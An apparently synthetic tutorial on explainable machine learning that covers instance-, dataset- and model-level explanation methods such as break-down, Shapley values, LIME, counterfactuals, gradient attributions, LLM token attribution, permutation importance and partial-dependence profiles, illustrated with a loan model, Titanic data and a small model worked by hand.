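# Explaining a model, a prediction or a dataset: methods at three levels and their use from first prototype to external audit

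## What can be explained about a model, and when in its life?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that develops methods for explaining what models do. The need for it grew with the size of models. A doctor can calculate a body mass index on paper and see how ten extra kilograms would change it, but nobody can follow a neural network that way. Christoph Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that a single prediction may take millions of multiplications. Researchers have responded by developing many explanation methods. Some explain a single output, some explain a model's behaviour over many cases, and some explain everything it has learned. Which method is useful depends on who wants the explanation and on whether the model is still a prototype or has been in service for years.

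### A model as a function

In the chapter *Model Development* of *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021), Przemyslaw Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski define a model as a function *f* that turns a list of numbers into a single number. The inputs are called features, or explanatory variables in statistics. For a bank that lends to private customers, the features might be an applicant's income, existing debts, years in the current job and missed payments. The output is an estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose probability is above a chosen limit.

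An image classifier fits the same definition, with pixels as features and the probability of one label as output. The book's *Introduction* warns that the framework may not suit models that generate text, but an analyst can apply it to a language model by choosing one number to explain, such as the probability of a particular next word.

To build the loan model, a developer collects past loans with known outcomes and splits them into training data and test data. The developer chooses a type of function with adjustable parameters, and a search procedure uses the training data to look for the parameter values that make the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the outcomes. A common choice is the average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))², where *y* is the actual outcome and *f*(*x*) is the prediction; the difference *y* − *f*(*x*) is the residual. Many developers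 add a penalty for complexity, which makes the search more likely to select simpler functions. The test data are not used for fitting, so the error on them is a fairer estimate of the model's error on new applicants.

The model *f* can have a low test error and still misrepresent why people default. The expected squared error of a prediction has three components: the variability of the outcome, which no model can remove; the square of the bias, which is the systematic gap between the model and the real average; and the variance that comes from fitting to one particular sample. A developer who only wants good predictions will knowingly accept some bias if this lowers the variance by more than it raises the squared bias. The best predictor may therefore distort how the world works, and a perfect explanation of that predictor would reproduce the distortion.

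*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) orders the possible claims by how much evidence they need. Claims about one fitted model need the least, followed by claims about the observed sample, the population and, finally, causes. For example, even if existing debts push up the loan model's output, paying them off would not necessarily make this applicant more likely to repay.

### Three levels of explanation

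An instance-level explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for one input. For an applicant who was refused, it might attribute most of the high predicted risk to missed payments, or show that the same person with half the debt would have passed. Developers also use these explanations to find out what drove a wrong prediction. *Introduction to Instance-level Exploration*, from the same book, gives the example of a patient who has a heart attack after receiving a very low risk score.

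The head of the credit department wants to know which features matter across applicants. This calls for a dataset-level explanation, which summarizes how a model behaves over a chosen set of observations. It can rank the features, show how the output changes on average as debt rises, or identify a group of people for whom the predictions are badly wrong. According to *Introduction to Dataset-level Exploration*, conclusions carry over to a population only if the observations are a representative sample of it. Past borrowers are not a representative sample of applicants, because the bank turned the riskiest applicants away. A ranking of features computed on borrowers can therefore differ from one computed on applicants, even for the same model.

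A model-level explanation describes what the model has learned as a whole, based on its structure, its internal representations or a simpler model that approximates it. If the loan model is a short decision tree, the analyst can print the tree. If it is a neural network, the analyst can look for the patterns its internal units respond to, or train a small tree to imitate the network and read that instead. A model-level explanation can reveal rules for rare cases that a summary of the model's behaviour on a dataset can miss. Suppose the model approves everyone whose income field is blank. If the dataset contains no blank income fields, the summary will not show this rule, but anyone who reads the tree will find it.

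Many authors use only two levels, local and global. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review of medical applications, lists this division among the most common ways to sort explanation methods, and the ISO/IEC technical specification TS 6254 (2025) applies it to methods that work on a finished model. "Local" means instance-level, but "global" is vaguer. Molnar ties it to average behaviour across a dataset, yet his list of global methods includes surrogate models, which are simple stand-ins for the entire model.

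Biecek and Burzykowski also use two levels, instance and dataset. Their dataset level covers much of what others call model-level, and in their opening chapter they promise techniques for examining trained models "as a whole". In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) instead call summaries over a dataset "model explanation" and keep a separate class for exploring the data alone. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), on vision models, separates individual predictions, internal mechanics and the influence of the data. Anyone who meets "global" or "model-level" in a paper can check whether the result would change if the author swapped the dataset and kept the same model.

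### Readable models and explanations after the fact

A developer can avoid part of the problem by choosing a model that people can read. Molnar calls this interpretability by design, meaning that the training algorithm searches only among interpretable models, such as linear regressions or short decision trees. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training.

Biecek and Burzykowski distinguish glass-box from black-box models, and put the number of coefficients that most people can understand in practice closer to ten than to a hundred. In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) reject the two-way division. They argue that a linear model with hundreds of variables is also hard to analyse, and that the label "transparent" creates an illusion that the model is correct and free of bias. The second point seems more important for the bank. A loan model that fits on one page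 can still treat applicants unfairly, although its short length makes the unfairness easier to find.

Some post hoc methods, called model-agnostic, need only the model's inputs and outputs. Molnar describes the steps they share: sampling data, changing something in it, collecting the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregating the results. With the loan model, an analyst might take a thousand past loans, shuffle the debt figures among them, run the model again and measure how much its error rises. The same procedure works on a neural network, on a random forest (a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees) and on a model that the bank can reach only through a vendor's interface. A team can also compare two models of different types using the same measure.

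Model-specific methods examine parts of the model itself. They may find the images to which one unit of a network responds most strongly, or use the network's gradients, the rates at which its output changes with each input. These methods show more directly how the model works, but each applies to only one type of model, so a new type may have no tools at first.

### The life of a model

*Model Development Process* (Biecek, 2019) adapts a scheme from software engineering to predictive models and divides their life into four phases. In the first, problem formulation, the team decides what the model is for, which data to use for training and validation, and which performance measures to use in judging whether the result is good enough. The bank would have to decide in this phase how many good customers it is willing to refuse to avoid one bad loan.

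The next phase is crisp modelling, in which the team builds quick first prototypes to find out whether its definition of success was right and how far away the solution is. In fine tuning, the team usually creates many models and selects the best by the agreed measure. Maintenance and decommissioning covers everything after release: periodic checks on accuracy and fairness, updates, and eventually retirement, which Biecek expects for every model. As an example of how quickly a model can decay, Biecek and Burzykowski cite Google's flu model, whose predictions were worse after two years than at the start.

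Every phase involves the same kinds of work, in changing proportions: preparing data, understanding data, assembling the model, auditing it and delivering it. "Audit" here means the team's own checks of performance, fairness and stability, not an external audit. It can come first, because a team may choose its performance measures before collecting any data.

A widely cited alternative has six stages: business and data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) developed it from an older data mining standard in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*.

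Explanations could be useful at any of these stages, and the ISO/IEC specification covers them from a system's inception to its retirement. In *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 people, including data scientists, safety engineers, managers and sales staff, and compared their answers with the research literature. They found, however, that most methods were concentrated at the evaluation stage and among data scientists. For the other stages, researchers had not explored the methods enough or practitioners had not adopted them.

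More than half of the interviewees worked in industrial automation, so the result may not hold for banks or hospitals. However, a literature review found a similar pattern. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani et al., 2025) reports that most earlier surveys concentrate on explaining predictions. Only a few cover explaining the data, and fewer still cover qualities of the model such as robustness and fairness.

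### The people involved

Developers build and repair the model. Validators are colleagues who test it, ideally without answering to the developers. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, calls this kind of checking "effective challenge" and describes it as the work of experts who have the skill to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. The guidance applies throughout a model's life, but it is not binding and excludes generative AI.

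Users are the people who act on the model's output, in the bank's case the loan officers. The people affected are the applicants, who may never see the model. An external reviewer is a person or body outside the development team that examines the model, such as an auditor, a regulator or an independent researcher. How much of the model reviewers may see varies widely. The ISO/IEC list of stakeholders is longer and includes data providers and system integrators, but it also distinguishes the user of a system from its "AI subject".

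These people want different things from an explanation. According to Baniecki and colleagues, validators, who check whether a model behaves as expected, are often interested in summaries over a dataset, while explanations of single outputs help with detailed debugging and with justifying a decision to an end user. *Position* distinguishes only two groups. Explanations for developers and auditors have to be faithful to the model and may be as technical as necessary, while those for customers and patients have to be simple. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a software toolkit of explanation methods, similarly contrasts the data scientist with the loan applicant.

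Problems tend to arise when one group hands its work to another. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a clear rationale. The decision-makers want to know whether they can trust the data in all operating conditions and how the prediction would change if they took some feasible action, but they can't learn either from the ranking.

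### A model small enough to check by hand

The loan model is convenient for stating questions, but it has too many moving parts for anyone to verify the answers with pencil and paper. A much smaller model will do for that. It has two features, *a* and *b*, each of which is either +1 or −1, and the four combinations are equally common in the data. Its output is

*f*(*a*, *b*) = 10 + 4*ab*.

The formula fully describes this model, so a reader can compare any explanation of it with what the model computes. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches that computation.

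| *a* | *b* | *f*(*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 14 |
| +1 | −1 | 6 |
| −1 | +1 | 6 |
| −1 | −1 | 14 |

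## How is a single prediction explained?

*Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) interprets the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as requiring banks to explain every credit decision and identify the characteristics that counted most against the applicant. A bank that uses logistic regression can do this easily, because the score is a sum with one term for each feature. If each missed payment adds 3 points to the risk score, an applicant with four missed payments scores 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 points higher on this feature than the average borrower, who has one. Those 9 points are the feature's contribution, and the contributions of all the features add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

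A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in an output. Break-down, Shapley values, LIME and the gradient methods are designed to produce one for models that are not simple sums. Ceteris paribus profiles and counterfactual explanations instead show what the model's output would be for a different input.

### Break-down attribution

Break-down requires the model, a dataset, the observation to explain and an order for the features. The analyst first computes the average prediction over the dataset, then overwrites the first feature in every row with the observation's value and computes the average prediction again. The change in the average is the first feature's contribution. The analyst leaves that column as it is and repeats the step with the next feature, continuing until every row is a copy of the observation. The average then equals the observation's own prediction,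 so the contributions always sum to that prediction minus the starting average.

The small model *f*(*a*, *b*) = 10 + 4*ab* has an average output of 10, and its output for the observation *a* = *b* = 1 is 14. Setting *a* to 1 in every row gives outputs of 14 and 6, which still average 10, so *a* contributes 0. Setting *b* to 1 as well raises the average to 14, so *b* contributes 4. The attribution is therefore (0, 4), but it would be (4, 0) if the analyst started with *b*. The formula treats *a* and *b* the same way, so nothing in the model justifies preferring either answer.

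The order in which variables are considered also changes their contributions in real data. In *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, Biecek and Burzykowski look at the males aboard the Titanic, of whom 20.5% survived. Of the 12 boys aged 16 or under in second class, 11 survived (91.7%). If the analyst considers class first, second class contributes −7 percentage points and being a boy contributes +78.2. If the analyst considers age first, being a boy contributes +20.2 and second class +51. The analyst's arbitrary choice of order therefore determines whether second class appears to have lowered a boy's chances of survival or greatly improved them.

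The order matters because the features interact: the effect of one depends on the value of another. An analyst can choose the order by a rule of thumb, such as starting with the feature that moves the average most when fixed alone. This takes little computation and gives short, readable plots, but it hides the dependence on order without removing it. In the small model the rule does not produce an order, because fixing any one feature alone leaves the average unchanged.

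In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) instead look for the interactions and report them. Their method, iBreakDown, measures how much the average prediction changes when the analyst fixes two features together, then subtracts the effect of fixing each one alone. For the small model this gives 4 − 0 − 0 = 4, so the explanation becomes a single entry, "*a* and *b* together: +4", which matches the formula. The chapter on interactions applies the method to a random forest's prediction for Johnny D, an eight-year-old first-class passenger whose fare was 72. First class alone raises the average prediction by 18.5 points and the fare alone raises it by 14.3, but together they raise it by only 9.8. A fare of 72 is high for the ship but low for first class, so together the two values indicate a cheap first-class ticket.

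Gosiewska and Biecek's results leave it unclear how often interactions matter in practice. They ran iBreakDown on 50 observations from each of 28 datasets, with four models per dataset, and write that about 71% of the 5,600 explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 36%. For random forests, the share was about half. The method also found interactions in 205 of 1,400 explanations of models that cannot contain any, which they attribute to correlations in the data. Because iBreakDown has no significance test, an analyst with a small dataset should be wary of the interactions it reports.

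### Shapley values

The other way to remove the dependence on order is to average each feature's break-down contribution over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among cooperating players. Here the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the prediction minus the average prediction.

Let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the analyst fixes the features in the set *S* at the observation's values. With *p* features in all, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

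φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *j*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The right-hand bracket is what *j* adds when it joins the features already fixed. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before *j*.

In the small model, *a* has two such sets, the empty set and {*b*}, each with weight ½. So φ(*a*) = ½(10 − 10) + ½(14 − 10) = 2. φ(*b*) is also 2, so the attribution is (2, 2). For the boys in second class, the same averaging gives +22 points for class and +49.2 for age.

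*Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, another chapter by Biecek and Burzykowski, lists four properties of these values:

- They add up to the prediction minus the average.
- Two features that always make the same difference get the same value.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- If a model is the sum of two other models, its values are the sums of theirs.

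Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized the method with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the name SHAP. The paper places six existing methods in one class of additive attributions and uses results from game theory to show that this class has a unique solution.

Computing Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. Twenty features can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, and even the formula that uses sets of features instead of orders requires over 500,000 sets for each feature. Fast algorithms exist for models built from decision trees. For other models, software draws a sample of orders, and Biecek and Burzykowski's package uses 25 by default.

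The average can also hide large differences between orders. For Henry, a 47-year-old first-class passenger, the fare's contribution ranged from −3.2 to +7.0 percentage points across 25 orders. The mean was 0.2, and an analyst who saw only that number would conclude that the fare did not matter. The chapter traces this weakness to the method's origin in game theory. Players in a game need a way to split a payoff, but an analyst wants to know how the features produce the output, and there may be no sensible way to split an interaction between features.

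### What counts as not knowing a feature?

The uniqueness result holds only once the analyst has defined *v*(*S*), and there are two common definitions. Under the marginal definition, the analyst fills in the missing features with values from randomly drawn rows and ignores any relation between features. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes Shapley values this way. Under the conditional definition, the analyst uses only values that are plausible given the fixed features.

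In the small model, *a* and *b* are independent, so both definitions give (2, 2). The definitions differ for the model *g*(*a*, *b*) = 10 + 4*a*, which does not depend on *b*, if *b* always equals *a* in the data. At *a* = *b* = 1, the marginal definition gives (4, 0). Under the conditional definition, fixing *b* first at 1 implies that *a* is also 1, which raises the average from 10 to 14. The attribution is therefore (2, 2), with half the credit going to *b*.

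The marginal definition shows which inputs the function uses, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as *a* = 1 with *b* = −1. The conditional definition avoids these combinations and shows which features carry information about the output, but it requires estimating how all the features depend on each other, which is hard. For someone checking whether a loan model uses an applicant's postcode, the marginal definition seems the better choice, since the conditional one could give the postcode a large value merely because it is correlated with income.

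Contributions explain how an applicant's prediction differs from the predictions for a comparison dataset, so the choice of dataset also matters. A refused applicant probably cares more about the comparison with applicants whom the bank accepted than about the comparison with the average applicant.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that even a complicated function may look almost like a straight line close to one point. LIME is a local surrogate method, which means that it fits a simple model to imitate the complex one near the observation. It has four steps:

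1. Create many altered copies of the observation.
2. Run the complex model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with few features to the outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

LIME fits a simple model *g*, whose coefficients are the explanation, by minimising Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² plus a penalty for complexity. Each *z* is an altered copy and π(*z*) is its weight.

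LIME creates altered copies differently for text, images and tables. For text, it deletes words. In an example from the university course slides *local model agnostic explanations*, a seven-word sentence that loses one word gets the weight 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels. For tables, implementations usually divide each numerical feature into bins and record whether the copy's value falls into the same bin as the original's.

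The small model shows how much an explanation depends on the weights. It has only four possible inputs, so no sampling is necessary. If a flipped sign counts as a removed word, the rule from the slides gives the original a weight of 1, the two inputs with one flipped sign ½ each, and the input with both flipped 0. Without the complexity penalty, the best linear fit is then *g* = 6 + 4*a* + 4*b*. It matches the model exactly at the three inputs with nonzero weight, but at the fourth it gives −2 where the true output is 14. Raising the fourth input's weight to ¼ lowers both coefficients from 4 to 1⅓. If all four inputs have equal weight, both coefficients are 0, and the explanation implies that neither feature matters.

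There is no rule for choosing the right width for the neighbourhood. Gosiewska and Biecek note that, for tabular data, there are also many ways to define similarity and to choose the distribution of the copies, and that the explanations are unstable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. As Bücker and colleagues point out, LIME's coefficients also do not add up to the prediction, so it is hard to tell how much of the output they leave unexplained.

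Gosiewska and Biecek compared the methods on one prediction. A random forest gave a two-year-old boy in second class on the Titanic a 96% chance of survival, and they computed these effects:

| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break-down, class before age | Break-down, age before class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | +0.41 | +0.81 | +0.27 |
| Sex | +0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Class | −0.03 | +0.24 | −0.07 | +0.48 |

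LIME's values are on a different scale, so only their signs can be compared with those of the other methods. The methods differ on whether the boy's age, sex and class each helped or harmed him. According to the paper, all of them should give similar results for a model without interactions.

### Asking what would happen with another input

A ceteris paribus profile plots the model's output for one observation as one feature varies over its whole range and the others stay fixed. If *x* is the observation, the profile for feature *j* is the function *h*(*z*) = *f*(*x* with feature *j* set to *z*). The profile does not divide credit for the prediction among the features. Some authors call the curve an individual conditional expectation.

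For the observation *a* = *b* = 1, the profile for *a* runs from 6 at *a* = −1 to 14 at *a* = +1. This profile is accurate and easy to understand, but it holds only for *b* = 1. When *b* is −1, the profile runs from 14 down to 6. A single profile therefore cannot show that the two features interact. To see the interaction, the analyst has to compare profiles for several observations or vary two features together.

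*Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, also from Biecek and Burzykowski's book, shows how Henry's predicted chance of survival varies with ticket class. The random forest predicts 25% in first class, 5% in second and 10% in third. It predicts 45% if he were deck crew, but he would then be a crew member who had paid a fare of 25. When features are correlated, changing one and holding the rest fixed can produce cases that do not exist, such as the chapter's example of a tiny apartment with a very large number of rooms, and the model's output for them may be arbitrary. Bücker and colleagues also object that someone has to look at a curve for every feature, which is a lot of work for a large model.

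A counterfactual explanation gives only the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Carrillo and colleagues consider such explanations simple and useful for people who have received an unfavourable decision. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that the bank's model would have accepted the same application with 4,000 euros less debt. To find a counterfactual, the computer searches for the input *x*′ closest to the original input *x* for which *f*(*x*′) falls on the other side of the limit and which the person could achieve.

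A counterfactual explanation describes the nearest input that would change the prediction, and finding it involves several choices. Measuring distance requires deciding, for example, how a thousand euros of debt compares with a year in the same job. The search must also be restricted to possible changes, since applicants cannot get younger or undo a missed payment. Without such restrictions, the nearest input may be useless as advice or describe a person who could not exist.

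There may also be several nearest inputs that change the decision. Suppose any output above 10 in the small model means refusal. At *a* = *b* = 1 the output is 14, and changing either *a* or *b* to −1 lowers it to 6, so there are two equally good counterfactuals. But an applicant who acts on both ends up at *a* = *b* = −1, where the output is 14 again. A bank that gives more than one counterfactual should therefore say that each is sufficient by itself and that combining them may not work.

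### Gradients and images

An image may have hundreds of thousands of pixels, and fixing or deleting them one at a time takes too long. If the model is a neural network and the analyst has access to its internals, a single backward pass can compute the gradient of a label's output, which is its rate of change with respect to each pixel. Plotting the size of the gradient at each pixel gives a heat map over the image.

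But a gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. When a network is almost certain that an image contains a dog, small changes to any pixel may barely affect its output, so the gradient is close to zero even over the dog. The raw maps also tend to be noisy. Carrillo and colleagues list several refinements, including SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network to produce a coarser map.

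Another refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input, often a black image, to the actual image. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's actual and baseline values. The results for all pixels sum to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline.

The small model's formula also works for values between −1 and +1, so readers can check this by hand. The gradient at *a* = *b* = 1 is 4 for each feature. Multiplying it by the feature values gives (4, 4), which sums to twice the difference between the output and the average. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) give (2, 2), the same as the Shapley values. From the baseline (−1, −1), where the output is also 14, they give (0, 0). As with Shapley values, the explanation depends on what the analyst compares the input with.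 With a black baseline, black pixels in an image always get an attribution of zero, even if the object is a black cat.

### Language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model only classifies a text, its output is a single number and the methods above apply with tokens as features. The integrated gradients method requires gradients with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Occlusion is a simple alternative that masks one token at a time and measures how far the output falls.

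Some analysts have also used attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens. These weights are easy to extract but are poor evidence. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) informally compared attention with other methods on one small sentiment classifier. In film reviews, attention often highlighted punctuation and other structural tokens instead of the words that expressed an opinion. Integrated gradients picked out the opinion words consistently, while SHAP values varied between runs. However, an explanation that matches a reader's intuition may still be unfaithful to the model.

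Free-text outputs raise further problems. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit from IBM Research and sets out the choices an analyst has to make, such as how to turn a response into a number. The analyst can measure how much the log probability of the exact original response drops when part of the prompt is removed. If the model's provider reveals only text, the analyst can generate a new response to the altered prompt and score its similarity to the original.

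Methods also differ in the size of the input pieces they score. The SHAP library gives each input token a separate score for each output token, so a 200-token answer to a 500-token prompt produces 100,000 numbers, many of them for fragments of words. MExGen, one of the toolkit's methods, scores whole sentences first and then splits up only some of them, which reduces both the number of scores and the number of times the model has to run.

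The choice of method also depends on access to the model. MExGen can work with probabilities or with text alone. Token Highlighter needs gradients, and scores each token by the size of the gradient at its embedding. In the toolkit's example, a prompt tells the model to act as a warrior training recruits and asks how the recruits can physically harm their attackers. The analyst chose to explain the probability of a compliant opening line. The sentence requesting harm scored highest, at 0.19, but the two harmless sentences before it scored 0.15 and 0.14, so the evidence for singling it out is modest. The scores also have no sign, so they don't show whether a sentence made compliance more or less likely. A third method, CELL, produces something close to a counterfactual. It rewords parts of the prompt until the response changes in a chosen way, such as contradicting the original response.

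Deleting a token leaves an odd sentence, and the model's reaction to the oddness contaminates the score. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this with the score

*A* = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ].

To compute the lower probability, the method puts every token in the model's vocabulary in the empty position and weights each by its probability under the model, given the rest of the prompt. This again uses the conditional definition of a missing feature, to which a language model is especially well suited because it already estimates which tokens go together. A positive score means that the token made the response more likely, while a negative score means that other tokens would have made it more likely.

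An analyst can follow up such a score by editing the prompt. In one case, researchers gave a small Llama model a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked for its launch year. The model gave the right year in a muddled reply. The second half of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score, and the model gave a higher probability to a token that would have made the word "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the reply became coherent. But the nonsense word "Passentence" had the same effect, so the label's meaning is very unlikely to have been the reason.

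The researchers also ran four tests of faithfulness. One removes the tokens with the highest scores and checks whether the response becomes much less probable, as it should if the scores are right. In most cases their method did better than five other methods or came close to the best. The comparison probably favours their method, because it computes its scores in a similar way, by replacing tokens and measuring the probability of the response. The experiments covered seven prompts and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The method is also slow, because it tries the entire vocabulary for each token of the prompt. The researchers expect that trying only the most probable tokens would save much of the time.

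All of these scores concern a single response. Running the same prompt again may produce a different response, with different important tokens. Asking the model to explain itself is no substitute for these scores, because its written reasons may not match its computation.

### What an attribution leaves open

Two models can have the same Shapley values but respond differently when an input changes. At *a* = *b* = 1, the small model and *k*(*a*, *b*) = 10 + 2*a* + 2*b* both output 14, both average 10, and both have Shapley values of (2, 2). But if *a* changes to −1, the output of *k* falls to 10 and that of the small model falls to 6. The Shapley value of 2 for *a* does not predict the effect of this change in either model. The way to find out what a model would do with another input is to run it on that input, as profiles and counterfactuals do.

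An attribution also does not show whether the prediction is right. If a loan model wrongly refuses a reliable customer because of a data entry error, the attributions for that refusal will add up just as well as those for a correct one.

None of these methods, including profiles and counterfactuals, can show what would happen if someone intervened in the world. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* illustrates this with a model that predicts the survival of lung-cancer patients from their treatment. Changing the treatment in the input shows how the prediction changes, but not how long the patient would live on the other treatment, because doctors may have given that treatment mainly to patients who were less ill to begin with. Researchers need a causal model or an experiment to answer that question.

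## How is a model's behaviour over a dataset explained?

Dataset-level methods summarise a model's behaviour over many observations in a few numbers and curves. They are useful when there are too many individual explanations to read, as when a bank computes an attribution for each of ten thousand borrowers. Bücker and colleagues recommend starting with the model's overall performance, then finding the features it depends on, and then examining how the output responds to each of them. Analysts usually add plots of the residuals, which can show where the errors are. In *Summary of Dataset-level Exploration*, Biecek and Burzykowski advise combining these tools because each gives only a partial view.

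### Overall performance

A performance measure compares the model's predictions with the actual outcomes. For numerical outcomes, a popular choice is the root mean squared error,

RMSE = √[ (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f*(*x*))² ],

where the sum runs over all *n* observations. The result has the same unit as the outcome, such as euros. For yes-or-no outcomes, many analysts use the AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

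A single average does not show how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose one model misjudges the price of each of 100 flats by 10 euros per square metre, while another is exactly right about 99 of them and wrong by 100 euros per square metre about the last. Both have an RMSE of 10. The study notes *Apartment-prices* give a milder example, in which a linear regression and a random forest have similar RMSEs on simulated flats, but the forest's errors are usually smaller and a few are very large.

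### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001, and other researchers later extended it to any model. In *Variable’s Importance*, another chapter of their book, Biecek and Burzykowski describe the procedure for a feature *j*:

1. Compute the model's loss *L* on the original data.
2. Shuffle the values of feature *j* among the observations and leave the other columns alone.
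3. Run the model on the altered data, without retraining it, and compute the new loss *L\**(*j*).
4. Report the difference *L\**(*j*) − *L* or the ratio *L\**(*j*) / *L*.

Both versions rank the features in the same order. For a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic, with 1 − AUC as the loss, sex comes first, followed by ticket class, age and fare. An analyst can also shuffle several columns together. For example, fare and class both reflect a passenger's wealth, so shuffling them together shows how much the model depends on wealth.

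Suppose, for example, that every true label equals the output of the small model from the earlier sections, *f*(*a*, *b*) = 10 + 4*ab*, so the model's mean squared error is 0. Shuffling *a* gives each row an even chance of getting the wrong sign for *a*. A wrong sign changes the output from 14 to 6 or from 6 to 14, so the squared error is 8² = 64. The expected mean squared error after the shuffle is therefore ½ × 64 = 32. The ratio version does not work here because it would divide by the original error, which is 0.

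Results can vary widely from one shuffle to another. With four rows, the column's two +1s and two −1s can be arranged in six equally likely ways. One leaves the column unchanged and gives an error of 0, one reverses every sign and gives 64, and the other four give 32. Biecek and Burzykowski therefore advise repeating the shuffle several times. When they averaged ten shuffles for the Titanic model, the only notable change was that two measures of family size swapped places in the ranking.

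Importance can also be negative. In the chapter's example with flats, shuffling the district lowered the RMSE of a support vector machine, another type of flexible model, from 985 to 950. Either this happened by chance or the model had learned something about districts that made its predictions worse. The chapter nevertheless describes district as the most important feature in all three of its models, although its figures support this only for the linear regression.

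A feature's importance also depends on the choice of loss. If shuffling a feature changes many applicants' predicted risks but moves no one across the bank's threshold for refusal, the feature has no importance when the loss is the share of wrong decisions. It may still be very important when the loss is the squared error of the predicted risks.

### Partial-dependence profiles

Permutation importance does not show whether the output rises or falls with a feature. For that, an analyst can average the ceteris paribus profiles of all observations. The result is the partial-dependence profile,

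PD(*z*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x* with feature *j* set to *z*).

To compute a feature's partial-dependence profile, the analyst sets the feature to the same value *z* in every row, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values of *z*. In *Partial-dependence Profiles*, the curve for age in a random forest fitted to the Titanic data falls steeply between the ages of 2 and 18. For simulated data on flats, a random forest's curve for the year of construction is U-shaped, with the highest predicted prices for very old and very new buildings.

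The U shape also explains why the year of construction had no importance in the linear regression, whose RMSE stayed at 282 when the year was shuffled. The price does depend on the year, but a straight line cannot represent a U, so the regression learned almost nothing from the feature. A low importance score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant to the outcome.

In the small model, setting *a* to +1 in every row gives outputs of 14 and 6, which average 10. Setting *a* to −1 gives 6 and 14, which also average 10. The partial-dependence profile of *a* is therefore flat at 10, even though shuffling *a* raises the expected squared error from 0 to 32.

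Both results are correct. When *a* goes from −1 to +1, the output rises by 8 in the rows where *b* is +1 and falls by 8 in the rows where *b* is −1. The profile averages these changes, so they cancel. Permutation importance squares each row's error before averaging, so the errors cannot cancel. The profile is useful for checking whether the average output would change if every row had the same *a*, and the importance score for checking whether the model's accuracy depends on each row's own value of *a*.

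Two formulas from sensitivity analysis make the difference exact. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give them for independent features:

main effect of *j* = Var( E[ *f* | feature *j* ] )

total effect of *j* = E( Var[ *f* | all features except *j* ] )

The main effect is the variance of the partial-dependence profile, which is 0 for *a*. The total effect also includes interactions. If *b* is known, the output is 14 or 6 with equal probability, so its variance, which is the total effect of *a*, is 16. Shuffling gives twice this number because it compares two independent draws of *a*, and the expected squared difference between such draws is twice their variance.

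Unlike Shapley values, the importance scores are also not shares of a total. Shuffling *a* alone, *b* alone or both together gives 32 each time.

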